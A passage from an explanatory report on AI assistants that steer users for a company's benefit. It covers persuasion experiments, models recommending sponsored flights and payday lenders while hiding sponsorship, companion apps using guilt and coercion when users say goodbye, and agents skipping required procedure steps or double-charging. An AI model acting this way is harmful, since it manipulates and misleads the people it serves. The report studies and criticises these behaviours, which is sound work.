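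Greubel and colleagues also report results for investors who paid in at least 67 units, for whom Fund B was better. Without advice, 87.7% of them chose correctly, but only about 48% did when a chatbot promoted Fund A. The researchers question whether financial literacy is enough to protect people. But many of these investors may not have understood the choice. Among those who paid in less, 72% also chose Fund B, which was wrong for them. A common habit of picking the lower percentage fee therefore probably explains much of the first group's success. The experiment shows that a chatbot can talk people out of this habit, which is easier than talking them out of a correct calculation.

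As in the bookshop, people had very little at stake. Under the published rules, choosing the worse fund cost at most about nine pence on average, so some investors may have thought the arithmetic was not worth doing. But small fee differences are easy to ignore in real investments too, even though they add up to large sums over 30 years.

### What the transcripts explain

Investors most often sent a single message, whether a chatbot or a person was advising them, and the number of messages did not differ significantly between the two, so the chatbots' greater success did not come from talking more. Both gave clear recommendations at similar rates. The chatbots mentioned fees more often (in 90.8% of conversations, against 80.5% for people) and used more analytical language, but these differences did not explain their success either.

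The researchers then had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was on a nine-point scale, without telling it who the adviser was. Chatbots averaged 6.22 and people 4.73. Chatbots had a lead of 12.2 percentage points in getting investors to choose the promoted fund. This lead shrank to 2.2 points when the analysis accounted for the persuasiveness score, but was 6.3 points when it also included the measures of language.

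These ratings are weak evidence about why people were persuaded. GPT-5 mini was rating conversations it had partly written, although a check with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the rater gave similar results. Even if the ratings are fair, a rating of "more persuasive" hardly explains the cause. Investors also knew whether they were talking to an AI, so they may have expected a machine to be better with numbers.

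Because so many investors sent only one message, a script with one good paragraph for each fund might have done nearly as well as the language model, though nobody tested this. Bank of America's Erica, which had served nearly 50 million users by August 2025, still uses predefined responses, so a bank could try to steer customers this way without a language model.

Greubel and colleagues propose that if two products offer the same benefits and one always leaves the client with less money, a firm should not recommend that one without recording a reason specific to the client. This check doesn't depend on investors being suspicious. It would catch many of the recommendations in the flight study, though it would not help with novels.

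### Seven ways to favour the company

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), Wu, Liu and colleagues at Princeton University and the University of Washington tested 23 language models. They first listed seven situations in which a chatbot's deployer and its user want different things. The list draws on US advertising rules and on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of cooperative conversation, in which speakers should be truthful, relevant and clear, and give as much information as the listener needs.

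| Situation | Reply that favours the company |
| --- | --- |
| Two products are equally good, but the sponsored one costs more | Recommend the sponsored product |
| The user asks to buy an unsponsored product | Bring up a sponsored alternative first |
| The user is comparing a sponsored product with another | Lie or use flattering language |
| The chatbot recommends a sponsored product | Leave out that it is sponsored |
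| The sponsored product has a flaw | Hide the flaw |
| The chatbot could do the task itself | Send the user to a sponsored service |
| A sponsored service would probably harm the user | Recommend it anyway |

In the main tests, each model played the assistant on a flight booking website. A customer wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai that day, and the model saw two similar flights. The unsponsored one cost $500 to $699 and the sponsored one $1,200 to $1,500. The sponsored flight therefore usually cost more than twice as much, although the paper's abstract describes it as almost twice as expensive.

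The system prompt encouraged the model to favour sponsors but did not require it to. Different versions contained a request to "prioritize displaying" sponsors' flights, a request to guide customers towards buying them, or a statement that company guidelines recommended favouring them. The wording made no significant difference.

### What the models recommended

When the customer asked for a suggestion, 18 of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. In a second test, the customer had already asked to book the cheaper flight. The table gives results for five of the newer models. The ranges cover different customers and reasoning settings, and the last two columns count only replies that mentioned the sponsored flight.

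| Model | Recommended the sponsored flight | Raised it when the customer had chosen the other | Described it more favourably | Did not clearly say it was sponsored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 100% | 93–97% | 35–38% |
| Qwen3 Next | 70% | 31–99% | 53–77% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–94% | 18–51% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 66–93% | 3–34% | 65–74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% | 56–90% | 0–4% | 95–100% |

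Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight, and most newer models nearly always gave the price. Models left out the sponsorship much more often. Claude Opus 4.5 almost never praised the sponsored flight above the other, but it hardly ever revealed why it mentioned that flight. GPT-4o graded these replies, so the exact rates depend partly on its judgement. The paper's text also gives lower figures than its table for how often Claude raised the sponsored flight.

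The last test is the most troubling. People who were short of rent money or had gambled away their savings asked what to do. The system prompt instructed the models to promote two payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, but only when this was "necessary for the user's benefit". Claude Opus 4.5 recommended the lenders in at most 1% of replies, while every other model tested did so in at least 60%. A model that recommended the sponsored flight was doing what the deployer wanted, but the models that often recommended the lenders did so even though the deployer's instruction gave them a reason not to.

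### What changed the recommendations

On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of customers with prestigious jobs, such as surgeons, and 48.6% of customers in disadvantaged circumstances, such as warehouse workers. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to inferred wealth, but the prosperous customers were mostly travelling for pleasure, to a concert or to see friends, while the others had urgent family or work problems. The models may have been more willing to sell an expensive ticket to someone going on holiday.

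A follow-up test handled wealth better by stating it outright, along with the commission that the site would earn. The researchers fitted this model to the results:

log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheaper price − dearer price) / wealth + γ × commission

Here α reflects how readily a model recommends the sponsored flight in general, β how much it responds to the customer's loss relative to their wealth, and γ how much it responds to the company's gain. For most models, β was positive and larger than γ. For Gemini 3 Pro, β was 2.57 and γ was 0.01, so its recommendations depended on what the customer could afford and almost not at all on whether the commission was 1% or 20%.

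Even when customers could afford only the cheaper flight, models recommended the more expensive one 21.4% of the time on average. Letting models reason before answering significantly increased how often they recommended it to wealthy customers, by 17.5 percentage points, but had no clear effect for other customers.

Adding an instruction to act only in the customer's interest helped with most models, but it usually had the opposite effect on GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, which often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. Deployers who want honest advice can't assume that asking for it in the system prompt will work.

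Customers may be able to protect themselves by asking for a neutral comparison table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight test on ten open models, whose weights anyone can download, and found that this request cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0%. It is easy to make, but only people who already suspect the advice are likely to think of it.

The flight tests measure what models recommend, not what people buy, since no human customer took part. A traveller who sees a price of $1,350 may well ask for something cheaper, and flight prices are much easier to compare than fund fees.

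The models in Wu and colleagues' study are no longer the newest, but a related weakness persists. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested AI agents that bought products on a user's behalf in a simulated shop. When the shop gave the top places to products labelled as sponsored, the share of purchases in which GPT-5.6 Sol chose the best product fell from 100% to 63.3%.

It is unclear how often real booking sites steer customers this way. *TourMart* (2026) found no travel platform that publishes a measure of whether its assistant's messages lead customers to worse matches. Companies usually compare versions of an assistant by how many bookings each produces, which does not show whether the bookings suit the customers.

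### How advertising works in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By October they were available in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* puts the number of advertisers in late August at 20,000.

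According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, adults on the Free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription, may see a labelled advertisement below an answer. OpenAI also shows advertisements while ChatGPT is generating an image, but does not place them near conversations about health or politics. More expensive plans have no advertisements, and users on the Free plan can turn them off if they accept fewer messages and lose some tools.

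ChatGPT's advertisements run on separate systems from the model that writes the answers, and by default that model cannot see them. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that a second language model uses the conversation to work out what the user wants and runs an auction among advertisers. The system can also draw on users' past chats unless they switch personalisation off. Advertisers see only totals, such as the number of clicks.

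In February, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) told users that the most relevant advertisement would appear first. The help page now says that the ranking also depends on how much advertisers bid.

In the flight tests, by contrast, the model that gave the advice was also told to favour sponsors. A model that has no information about which company is advertising cannot slant its answer towards that company, so Wu and colleagues' rates are not evidence that ChatGPT's answers favour its advertisers. The rates are more relevant to assistants on shopping and booking sites, where the deployer earns money from the products being discussed.

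In September, OpenAI announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI* that it was testing Sponsored Agents, which let a user who clicks on an advertisement chat with an agent sponsored by the business. OpenAI's promise that advertisements don't influence answers covers only ChatGPT's own replies, and the business has a reason to make its agent promote it. Whether the agent gives fair advice will depend on what the business can tell it to do and on whether users notice that they are no longer talking to ordinary ChatGPT.

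### Whether the separation will last

OpenAI argues that advertising pays for free access. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported in August that advertisements were earning at a rate of $1 billion a year and helped keep ChatGPT available to more than a billion weekly users. The company also argues that advertisements can introduce people to useful products they would not have found. In March it reported that users rarely dismissed the advertisements and that its measures of consumer trust were unaffected.

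Free access is a benefit, particularly to people who can't pay for a subscription. The trust figures are less reassuring, because investors in the fund experiment also trusted a chatbot that was steering them to the worse fund. Users who didn't notice the bias would keep trusting the answers.

Critics worry mainly about what OpenAI could do later. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, asks whether payments might come to bias a model's answers, and cites a review of 121 randomised trials that found AI as good as people at changing attitudes and behaviour. The researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI two days after the advertisements began. According to *How do ChatGPT ads work?*, an anonymous website, she believed the advertisements put users' candour with ChatGPT at risk. The website also mentions a December 2025 news report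 about internal mock-ups in which sponsored content could get priority in answers. OpenAI denied that these reflected its plans.

The critics have not shown that advertisements alter ChatGPT's answers today, but their argument about incentives is stronger. OpenAI was earning $1 billion a year from advertisements, only about a dollar per weekly user, so it has good reason to look for ways to earn more. The separation between answers and advertisements is company policy, and OpenAI could change it without users seeing any difference in the chat window.

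Outsiders can only partly check the policy. They could ask the same shopping questions from accounts with and without advertisements and count how often the answers name each advertiser. A consistent difference would be strong evidence that the separation had failed. But if OpenAI trained the model in a way that favoured advertisers in every account, this comparison would not detect it.

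## Companion apps: emotional pressure and dependence

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer a language model to talk to as a friend, a partner or a fictional character. The conversation is the product, whereas a shop's chatbot makes money when a customer buys something. The companies behind companion apps earn from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, which all tend to bring in more when people stay longer. Users confided in ELIZA too, but its maker gained nothing from keeping them there.

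De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, puts Character.AI's active users at 28 million and Replika's at 2.5 million.

### Saying goodbye to six apps

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what happens when a user tries to leave a conversation. Most people close a chatbot without saying goodbye, but farewells appeared in 11.5% of conversations on Flourish, a wellness companion, and 23.2% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. In the longest conversations, the figure passed 50%. A farewell signals that the user is about to leave while the software can still reply.

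The team then tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with each app's chatbot, and then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers independently sorted the replies, 200 from each app.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
| --- | --- |
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
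| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% leaves out Flourish, and the figure for all six apps is 31%. The abstract also describes the 1,200 farewells as real, although only the apps were real, not the users. De Freitas told the university's newspaper that the number was much larger than the team had expected (Harvard Gazette's *'I exist solely for you, remember?'*, 2025).

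The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?" A friend might say that innocently, so whether it counts as manipulation is debatable. If this tactic is excluded, at least 246 of the 1,000 replies from the other five apps would still count as manipulative. Some of those are hard to excuse. In one, a chatbot playing a male character described grabbing the user's wrist to stop them leaving.

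### How long people stayed

De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect of such replies by having 1,161 people talk for 15 minutes to Jessie, a companion based on GPT-4. Each participant then said goodbye, and the software answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative lines based on the apps' replies. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people imagined using a companion app, read one of these lines or a neutral reply, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app on a scale from 0 to 100.

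| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

The 14-fold rise in engagement that news coverage often attributes to these tactics refers only to the number of messages after the "one more thing" line, which rose from 0.23 to 3.60. The same line increased engagement time by about 80 seconds.

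Part of the gain may come from giving people something to answer rather than from emotional pressure. The neutral goodbye did not call for a reply, while people who read "one more thing" practically have to ask what it is. A friendly question without pressure might also have kept people talking, but the experiment did not include one.

Enjoyment explained none of the extra messages. Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", and anger explained some of the extra messages after each of the five lines. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had written back. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the reply was polite. One participant, whom Jessie had just grabbed by the arm, suggested talking again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

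The same politeness may have helped the loan bot, but its customers did not know it was a machine. Jessie's users did know, so telling people that they are talking to an AI would not have removed the pressure.

### The cost to the company

The clingy and coercive lines made people much more likely to say they would quit the app and warn others about it. The "one more thing" line did not differ significantly from the neutral reply on either rating, though people did recognise it as more manipulative. A company that tested all five lines would have good reason to drop the arm-grabbing one and keep "one more thing", which works best. However, people were rating an imaginary app, and the experiment did not track whether real customers cancelled.

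De Freitas's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a summary of the research for a Harvard webinar, adds that curiosity influences people less when they perceive an intent to manipulate them. This gives users some protection, but only if they recognize the purpose of the app's message.

### Where the tactics came from

It is unknown why the apps' chatbots wrote these replies. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether developers asked for them, whether they emerged from training, and whether the designers knew how common they were.

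A character could object to a goodbye because the company's system prompt tells the model to keep users from leaving, or because of how the character was written. Users write many of the characters on Character.AI, and a model that plays a jealous boyfriend well will object to a goodbye without any instruction from the company. The researchers chose at random from popular characters on Character.AI, PolyBuzz and Talkie, so their sample may have included characters like this.

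Training could have the same effect. If a company rewards a model for long sessions, the model will learn whatever delays the user's leaving. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) write in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that even ordinary training on user ratings may push models this way, because people usually rate short, isolated conversations, where a warm and personal manner is most appealing. They scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 on how much each tried to build a relationship with the user. The scores rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale.

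Models also imitate human writing, in which clingy lovers are common, and one needy line in the context makes another more likely. Jessie provides a small hint of this. After the prewritten line about existing solely for the user, Jessie later added, "Don't I matter to you at all?"

Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them. None of its 200 replies was manipulative, so its true rate is probably below 1.5%. The app is built for wellbeing, had no paid extras at the time, and belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company committed to a social purpose as well as profit. The audit can't show which of these mattered. Advertising alone does not explain the differences between apps, since Replika carried no advertisements but had more than twice the rate of Chai, which did.

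Any of these companies could have run the same test on its own app. On Klenk's account, a company that never did may be manipulating its users through carelessness.

### Guilt from a script

A scripted app could do much of this too. In the experiments, the first reply to each goodbye was a fixed sentence that was the same for everyone in a group. Websites have long used "confirm-shaming", in which the button for refusing an offer has a label such as "No, I like paying full price".

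A fixed line loses its effect with repetition. Someone who hears "one more thing" every evening will soon stop asking what it is. An inspector would also find a fixed line by saying goodbye once. Chai gives manipulative replies to 13.5% of goodbyes, so an inspector would need to say goodbye about 21 times for a 95% chance of seeing one.

A language model can also use what the user has told it. If a user has confided that their father walked out on them, the model can compare the user's goodbye to the father's leaving. The audit would have missed such replies because each conversation was new and only four exchanges long.

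### Relief from loneliness

Some people do feel less lonely after talking to a companion. In the 2026 review, De Freitas, who also led research on this, reports that a conversation with an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as one with a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, mainly because people felt heard. In another study, college students given a wellness companion for six weeks reported better wellbeing than students without one. In a survey of Replika users, 3% said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. These are self-reports, but it would be wrong to dismiss them.

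The relief from loneliness seems to be short-lived. Over a week of daily use, it returned with each session but did not build up. In one study, daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot did, although the human pairs had also met briefly in person.

An hour of relief from a companion app is valuable, and it also gives users a reason to return the next day, which benefits the company. Regular users become attached. Replika users rated themselves as closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member.

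De Freitas argues that attachment makes guilt appeals more powerful, because a chatbot that acts hurt makes users want to look after it. The experiments with Jessie give this little support. Of the five lines tested, "I exist solely for you" kept people for the shortest time, and guilt did not explain any of the effects. But the participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year may react quite differently.

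### Four weeks with a chatbot

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI looked for longer-term effects in a four-week experiment in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to have conversations that were personal, non-personal or on any subject they liked. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

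None of the assigned conditions significantly affected any of these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes whichever condition they were in, and those who trusted it more or felt more drawn to it were more emotionally dependent.

The link between heavier use and loneliness is only a correlation. Using the chatbot more may have made people lonelier, or lonelier people may have used it more. Everyone in the experiment used a chatbot, so the results also can't show whether they would have been better off without one.

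Kirk and colleagues changed the chatbot's behaviour more directly. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations, to make five versions of the open model Llama 3.1, ranging from cold and formal to openly seeking a relationship. Each of 2,028 British adults was randomly assigned one version and talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

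At first, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Even so, over the month, people with the warmer versions were 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and by the end they were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. The effects peaked at moderate warmth, because people found the most effusive version off-putting. The typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that peak.

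The warmer versions improved people's mood just after a conversation, but after four weeks they had no detectable effect on emotional health or loneliness. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning that their attachment grew while their liking fell. They estimate that giving 23 people a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one would lead one more person to show these signs. These shifts on rating scales among ordinary adults fall far short of clinical addiction.

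This is stronger evidence than the MIT and OpenAI correlations, because the study assigned the warm chatbot to users at random. It suggests that a company can increase attachment without making users better off.

For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used the app more intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and sustained use was associated with slightly lower wellbeing. People who used it more at follow-up also spent less time with others in person, which statistically accounted for most of the link with lower wellbeing. But the survey measured app use and time with others at the same time, so people may have turned to the app because they were already seeing less of their friends.

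### Handing over decisions

Users can also come to depend on a chatbot for decisions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, a general assistant, from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, Claude models read and classified the conversations.

In some conversations, people asked Claude for every message they sent to a romantic interest, through 50 to 100 exchanges or more. Claude supplied the exact wording and emojis and told them how many hours to wait before sending. Other people asked Claude whether to shower or eat first.

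Fewer than one conversation in a thousand carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, and severe cases of users handing over decisions were rarer still. But about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk to the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with less than 1% of those on software. About one conversation in 5,600 showed signs that the user had acted on Claude's words against their own values, including some in which the user had sent a message Claude drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me".

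These rates are approximate. The classifier's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels. The count of regretted actions is probably too low, since most people who regret a message have no reason to return and tell the chatbot.

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with at least a moderate risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. People may want someone else to decide for them, and sometimes they may be right to. But a company that trains its model on these ratings could teach it to make more decisions for users, even if the company has no interest in keeping them in the app.

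## Agent Script: fixed rules around a language model

Salesforce sells software for managing sales and customer service. In 2024 it launched Agentforce, a platform for building AI agents that answer customers and act for them, for instance by changing an order. At first, a language model made all of these agents' decisions. In October 2025 the company introduced Agent Script, a programming language in which a business writes fixed rules for some steps and leaves the rest to the model. Agents built this way are hybrids, like the generative Woebot with its guardrails, but they can also move money.

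### Why Salesforce added rules

*Introducing Hybrid Reasoning with Agent Script* (Winkelmeyer, 2025), the launch announcement, named order refunds and loan applications as tasks that must follow strict, predictable steps. A later Salesforce guide for software architects describes more openly what had gone wrong. The model chose each action based on the customer's latest message, so identical requests could be handled differently, and a procedure that worked in testing could go differently with customers. The agent kept no record of finished steps, so it might return to one the customer had already completed. The business could not explain to an auditor why the agent had skipped a check on a loan application, beyond saying that the agent had chosen to do so.

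The company had similar trouble with its own agents. Salesforce's *The "Intern" in the Machine* describes one that quizzed sales staff about new products. Its behaviour drifted from its purpose as it processed new documents and messages. One day it asked about the main selling points, and the next it focused on a minor technical detail from a 50-page paper. Another agent, given a broad instruction to be helpful, recommended competitors' software to Salesforce's customers.

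In December 2025 The Information reported that Salesforce's executives were losing confidence in language models. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* quotes Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president of product marketing, as saying "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago". Parulekar blamed the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore specific instructions. A spokesperson denied that the company was backing away from language models.

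In an interview with Morgan in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?*, Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce's AI business, also disputed the report. But he agreed that models follow instructions less consistently as procedures grow more complex, and said that "90% consistency is not okay" in finance or healthcare. The executives largely agree about this weakness, though they describe the company's confidence in language models differently.

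*LLM-as-Code* (2026) explains why better prompts don't fully fix the problem. A model samples each decision from a range of likely ones, so an instruction makes the right action more likely but doesn't guarantee it. If a model follows each step with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it completes n steps without a mistake with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes a ten-step procedure correctly 90% of the time and a twenty-step one 82%. Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent, but the calculation shows how a model that seems reliable in a short demonstration can be unreliable in a long procedure.

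### How the script divides the work

An agent's script contains two kinds of instruction. Logic instructions are ordinary code, such as conditions, sums, database lookups and a fixed order of actions. Prompt instructions are plain-language guidance for the model. Salesforce's software runs the logic and calls the model when it reaches a prompt instruction. The model also handles a few general jobs, such as working out what the customer wants. Salesforce advises businesses to write rules as code whenever they can.

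A developer can put code in a block that runs before the model sees anything, which suits checks such as whether the customer has logged in. According to the guide, a check in this block runs every time, while the model may not follow a prompt telling it to "always run" the check.

The strongest control is a gate, a condition that a developer attaches to an action such as paying a refund. While the condition is false, the software leaves the action off the list of tools it gives the model, so the model cannot call it, whatever the customer says. The code also has to make the condition false again after the action runs, because otherwise the model may repeat the action.

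Rules written as code can still fail if a developer puts them in the wrong place. Agent Script has a second block for checks that run after the model replies, but if an action is set to display its result directly to the customer, the software leaves the cycle early and skips that block.

### A refund request, step by step

Salesforce's worked example is a bank transfer, but the same pattern would suit a refund at the outdoor shop. Suppose the shop takes back unworn boots within 30 days, and staff must approve any refund above $200. A logged-in customer types, "My trip's off and I never wore the boots. Can I get my money back?"

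| Step | Rule or model | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Model | Recognises a refund request |
| 2 | Rule | Confirms the login and loads the order: boots for $180, delivered 12 days ago |
| 3 | Model | Interprets "never wore" as meaning that the boots are unworn |
| 4 | Rule | Compares 12 days with 30 and $180 with $200, then opens the gate |
| 5 | Model | Explains that the boots qualify and asks whether to go ahead |
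| 6 | Model | Calls the refund tool once the customer agrees |
| 7 | Rule | Pays the $180 recorded in the order and closes the gate |
| 8 | Model | Writes a confirmation |

If the boots had arrived 40 days ago, the gate at step 4 would have stayed closed. The model could have explained the policy or offered to pass the request to staff, but it could not have paid, even if the customer insisted that a manager had agreed. The model also cannot pay $810 instead of $180, because the amount comes from the order.

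Step 3 is a weak point. Salesforce warns developers never to let the model set the variable that opens a gate. But the shop's database does not record whether anyone has worn the boots, so the rule at step 4 relies on how the model interprets the customer's message. The shop could avoid this by asking the customer to tick a box.

The gate also controls only the payment. With the gate closed, the model could still tell the customer that the refund was on its way, a false promise much like the one Jake Moffatt was given. Salesforce's software can check a reply against the data it has retrieved, but it uses a language model to do so.

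### What Salesforce has reported since

The new version of Agentforce became generally available in February 2026. Morgan repeats Salesforce's figure of more than 18,500 customers "adopting or deploying" Agentforce, which may include many whose agents had not yet served anyone. The Decoder reported that annual sales were on track to exceed $500 million. TechRadar's *Salesforce AI agent platform hasn't delivered meaningful growth two years after launch* put the figure at about $1.2 billion by August 2026, although its headline finding came from a report on customers.

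In September, Salesforce added agents for particular jobs, including a help agent called Casey and a shopper agent called Carter (Tredger, 2026, *Salesforce deploys new AI agents amid rising AI adoption*). Another agent, Hunter, which contacts potential buyers, was due to stay in a pilot until November (Rijo, 2026, *Salesforce agents gain a runtime that pursues goals over weeks, not chats*). An agent that pursues a sale for weeks has many more chances to put pressure on a customer than one that answers a single question.

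Salesforce also claims that its way of testing and adjusting agents is 6 to 10 times faster than traditional coding, but gives no measurements to support this. These figures come from the vendor and mostly describe how well the product sells. None shows whether agents skip fewer steps than before Agent Script.

### One long prompt or one step at a time

Balaji and colleagues' JourneyBench test compares a long prompt with code control, which is close to comparing the old Agentforce with the new one. Code control raised GPT-4o's average score from 0.564 to 0.717, and GPT-4o-mini reached 0.649 with it. A skipped step lowers the score far more than a wrong value does.

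Suppose a loan procedure requires three tool calls containing five values. An agent that makes all three calls in order but enters one wrong credit score gets 4/5, or 0.8. If it skips the risk check, it gets zero, even if every value it enters is correct. Because the average includes partial credit, 0.717 does not mean that 71.7% of customers got flawless service.

The averages hide where the gain came from:

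| Situation | GPT-4o, long prompt | GPT-4o, code control | GPT-4o-mini, long prompt | GPT-4o-mini, code control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything works | 0.871 | 0.873 | 0.720 | 0.718 |
| A tool fails | 0.511 | 0.857 | 0.326 | 0.816 |
| The customer leaves out a detail | 0.309 | 0.530 | 0.263 | 0.414 |

For these two models, the rules made almost no difference when everything went to plan. They helped when the agent should have stopped, because the code did not move on to the next step. A shop that tests its agent only with cooperative customers and working software could easily conclude that the rules are unnecessary.

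*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) compared several kinds of help that Agent Script combines. A simulated user asked an agent to carry out the steps of a purchasing project, sometimes out of order, and cancelled some of them. A project counted as a success only if the agent made no mistakes. Qwen3-235B, an open model run without step-by-step reasoning, succeeded in 38% of projects when it had only the conversation. An accurate checklist of finished, blocked and cancelled steps raised this to 55%, and a direct instruction at each turn raised it to 84%. When software also rejected any action that broke the rules, the rate reached 98%.

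In one of the published conversations, the checklist didn't stop the model from repeating a finished step. The user mentioned the step again without asking for it to be redone. The model wrote that the checklist already marked the step as done, then booked it a second time. A refund agent that made the same error would pay the customer twice.

When the model reasoned before each reply, instructing it and blocking it no longer gave significantly different results. Blocking can also do harm. In another test, the software had to judge from free text whether it was time to act, and enforcing its judgement made a smaller model do worse than it did with no help. The boots example carries the same risk, because if the software misreads the customer's message, a strict rule will wrongly refuse the refund every time.

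### Newer models on company procedures

Models newer than those in JourneyBench still often break procedures. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 customer service tasks in banking, insurance, healthcare and other regulated fields. It checked separately whether the agent reached the right result and whether it followed the required process. In one task, an agent can file a customer's dispute correctly but fail to tell the customer, as US rules require, that the bank also needs the complaint in writing.

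The agents reached the right result in 69.3% of the 840 runs, but did so by the required process in only 13.8%. The best model on this combined measure, GLM-5.1, scored 21.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored 20.8%. In banking, the agents reached the right result in 94.3% of runs, but did so by the required process in only 5.7%.

The standard is strict, because a run fails if it misses even one minor requirement. A language model made many of these judgements, but an expert who read 120 conversations agreed with 95% of the model's failure verdicts in them, so grading errors are unlikely to explain most of the gap. The researchers had used those conversations to refine the grader, which makes the check less independent. Genesys, which sells customer service software, helped fund the work and employs one of the authors.

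These agents already worked under a fixed rule. They could draft a form, but the software submitted it only after the customer had confirmed the details. When GPT-5.4 could submit forms itself, its rate of fully correct runs fell from 20.8% to 0.8%. Nearly all of the drop came from checks on the submission step. With those checks excluded, the rate was 18.3%, which is not significantly different from 20.8%. The rule therefore made submission more reliable, but there is no clear sign that it made the agent more careful about anything else.

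In October 2026, Salesforce researchers published *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a benchmark that tested sixteen systems on 555 business tasks, some adapted from the company's public Agent Script examples. A run counted as a success only if it passed every check for its task. The checks could cover the actions, their order, the reply and the final records. Success rates ranged from 64.3% to 83.6%, with Gemini 3.8 Flash first and Claude Opus 5 second. Customer support was the hardest field, with an average success rate of 56.4%.

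In the four systems tested for this, grading only the agent's reply would have overstated success by 10.5 to 11 percentage points. In one run, the agent's reply was fine, but it had charged a $15.50 purchase twice. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 85.5% success over three rounds but succeeded all three times on only 78.2% of tasks, so identical requests still sometimes have different outcomes.

On tasks with an explicit prohibition, agents respected it in 91.2% of runs but completed the whole task correctly in only 66.8%. A well-placed gate could bring compliance close to 100%, but it would not help an agent that obeys the prohibition and then fails to finish the task. All sixteen systems ran inside the same framework, which limited the tools available at each turn, so the benchmark cannot measure how much such limits help.

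Two other studies from 2026 do compare newer models with and without outside control, with differing results. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) ran four open models on procedures from 13 kinds of business. The model either got the whole procedure in its prompt or received one step at a time from a server. In a test of checks on business customers, models given the whole procedure had skipped the prescribed checks in 31% to 49% of the runs that ended in a correct answer. When the server released the steps one at a time, this fell to between 0% and 8%.

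In the 12 kinds of business where Schabert and Peters could measure tool use reliably, stepwise control raised the share of runs that used at least half the expected tools from 76–95% to 95–99%. That standard is lenient, and two of the models did worse under control when they had to use every expected tool. The three larger models' share of correct answers also fell by 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points. The losses were greatest in procedures with many branches, where it helps to look ahead. Stepwise control also cost two to three times as much. Schabert works at Amazon, which sells services for running such agents.

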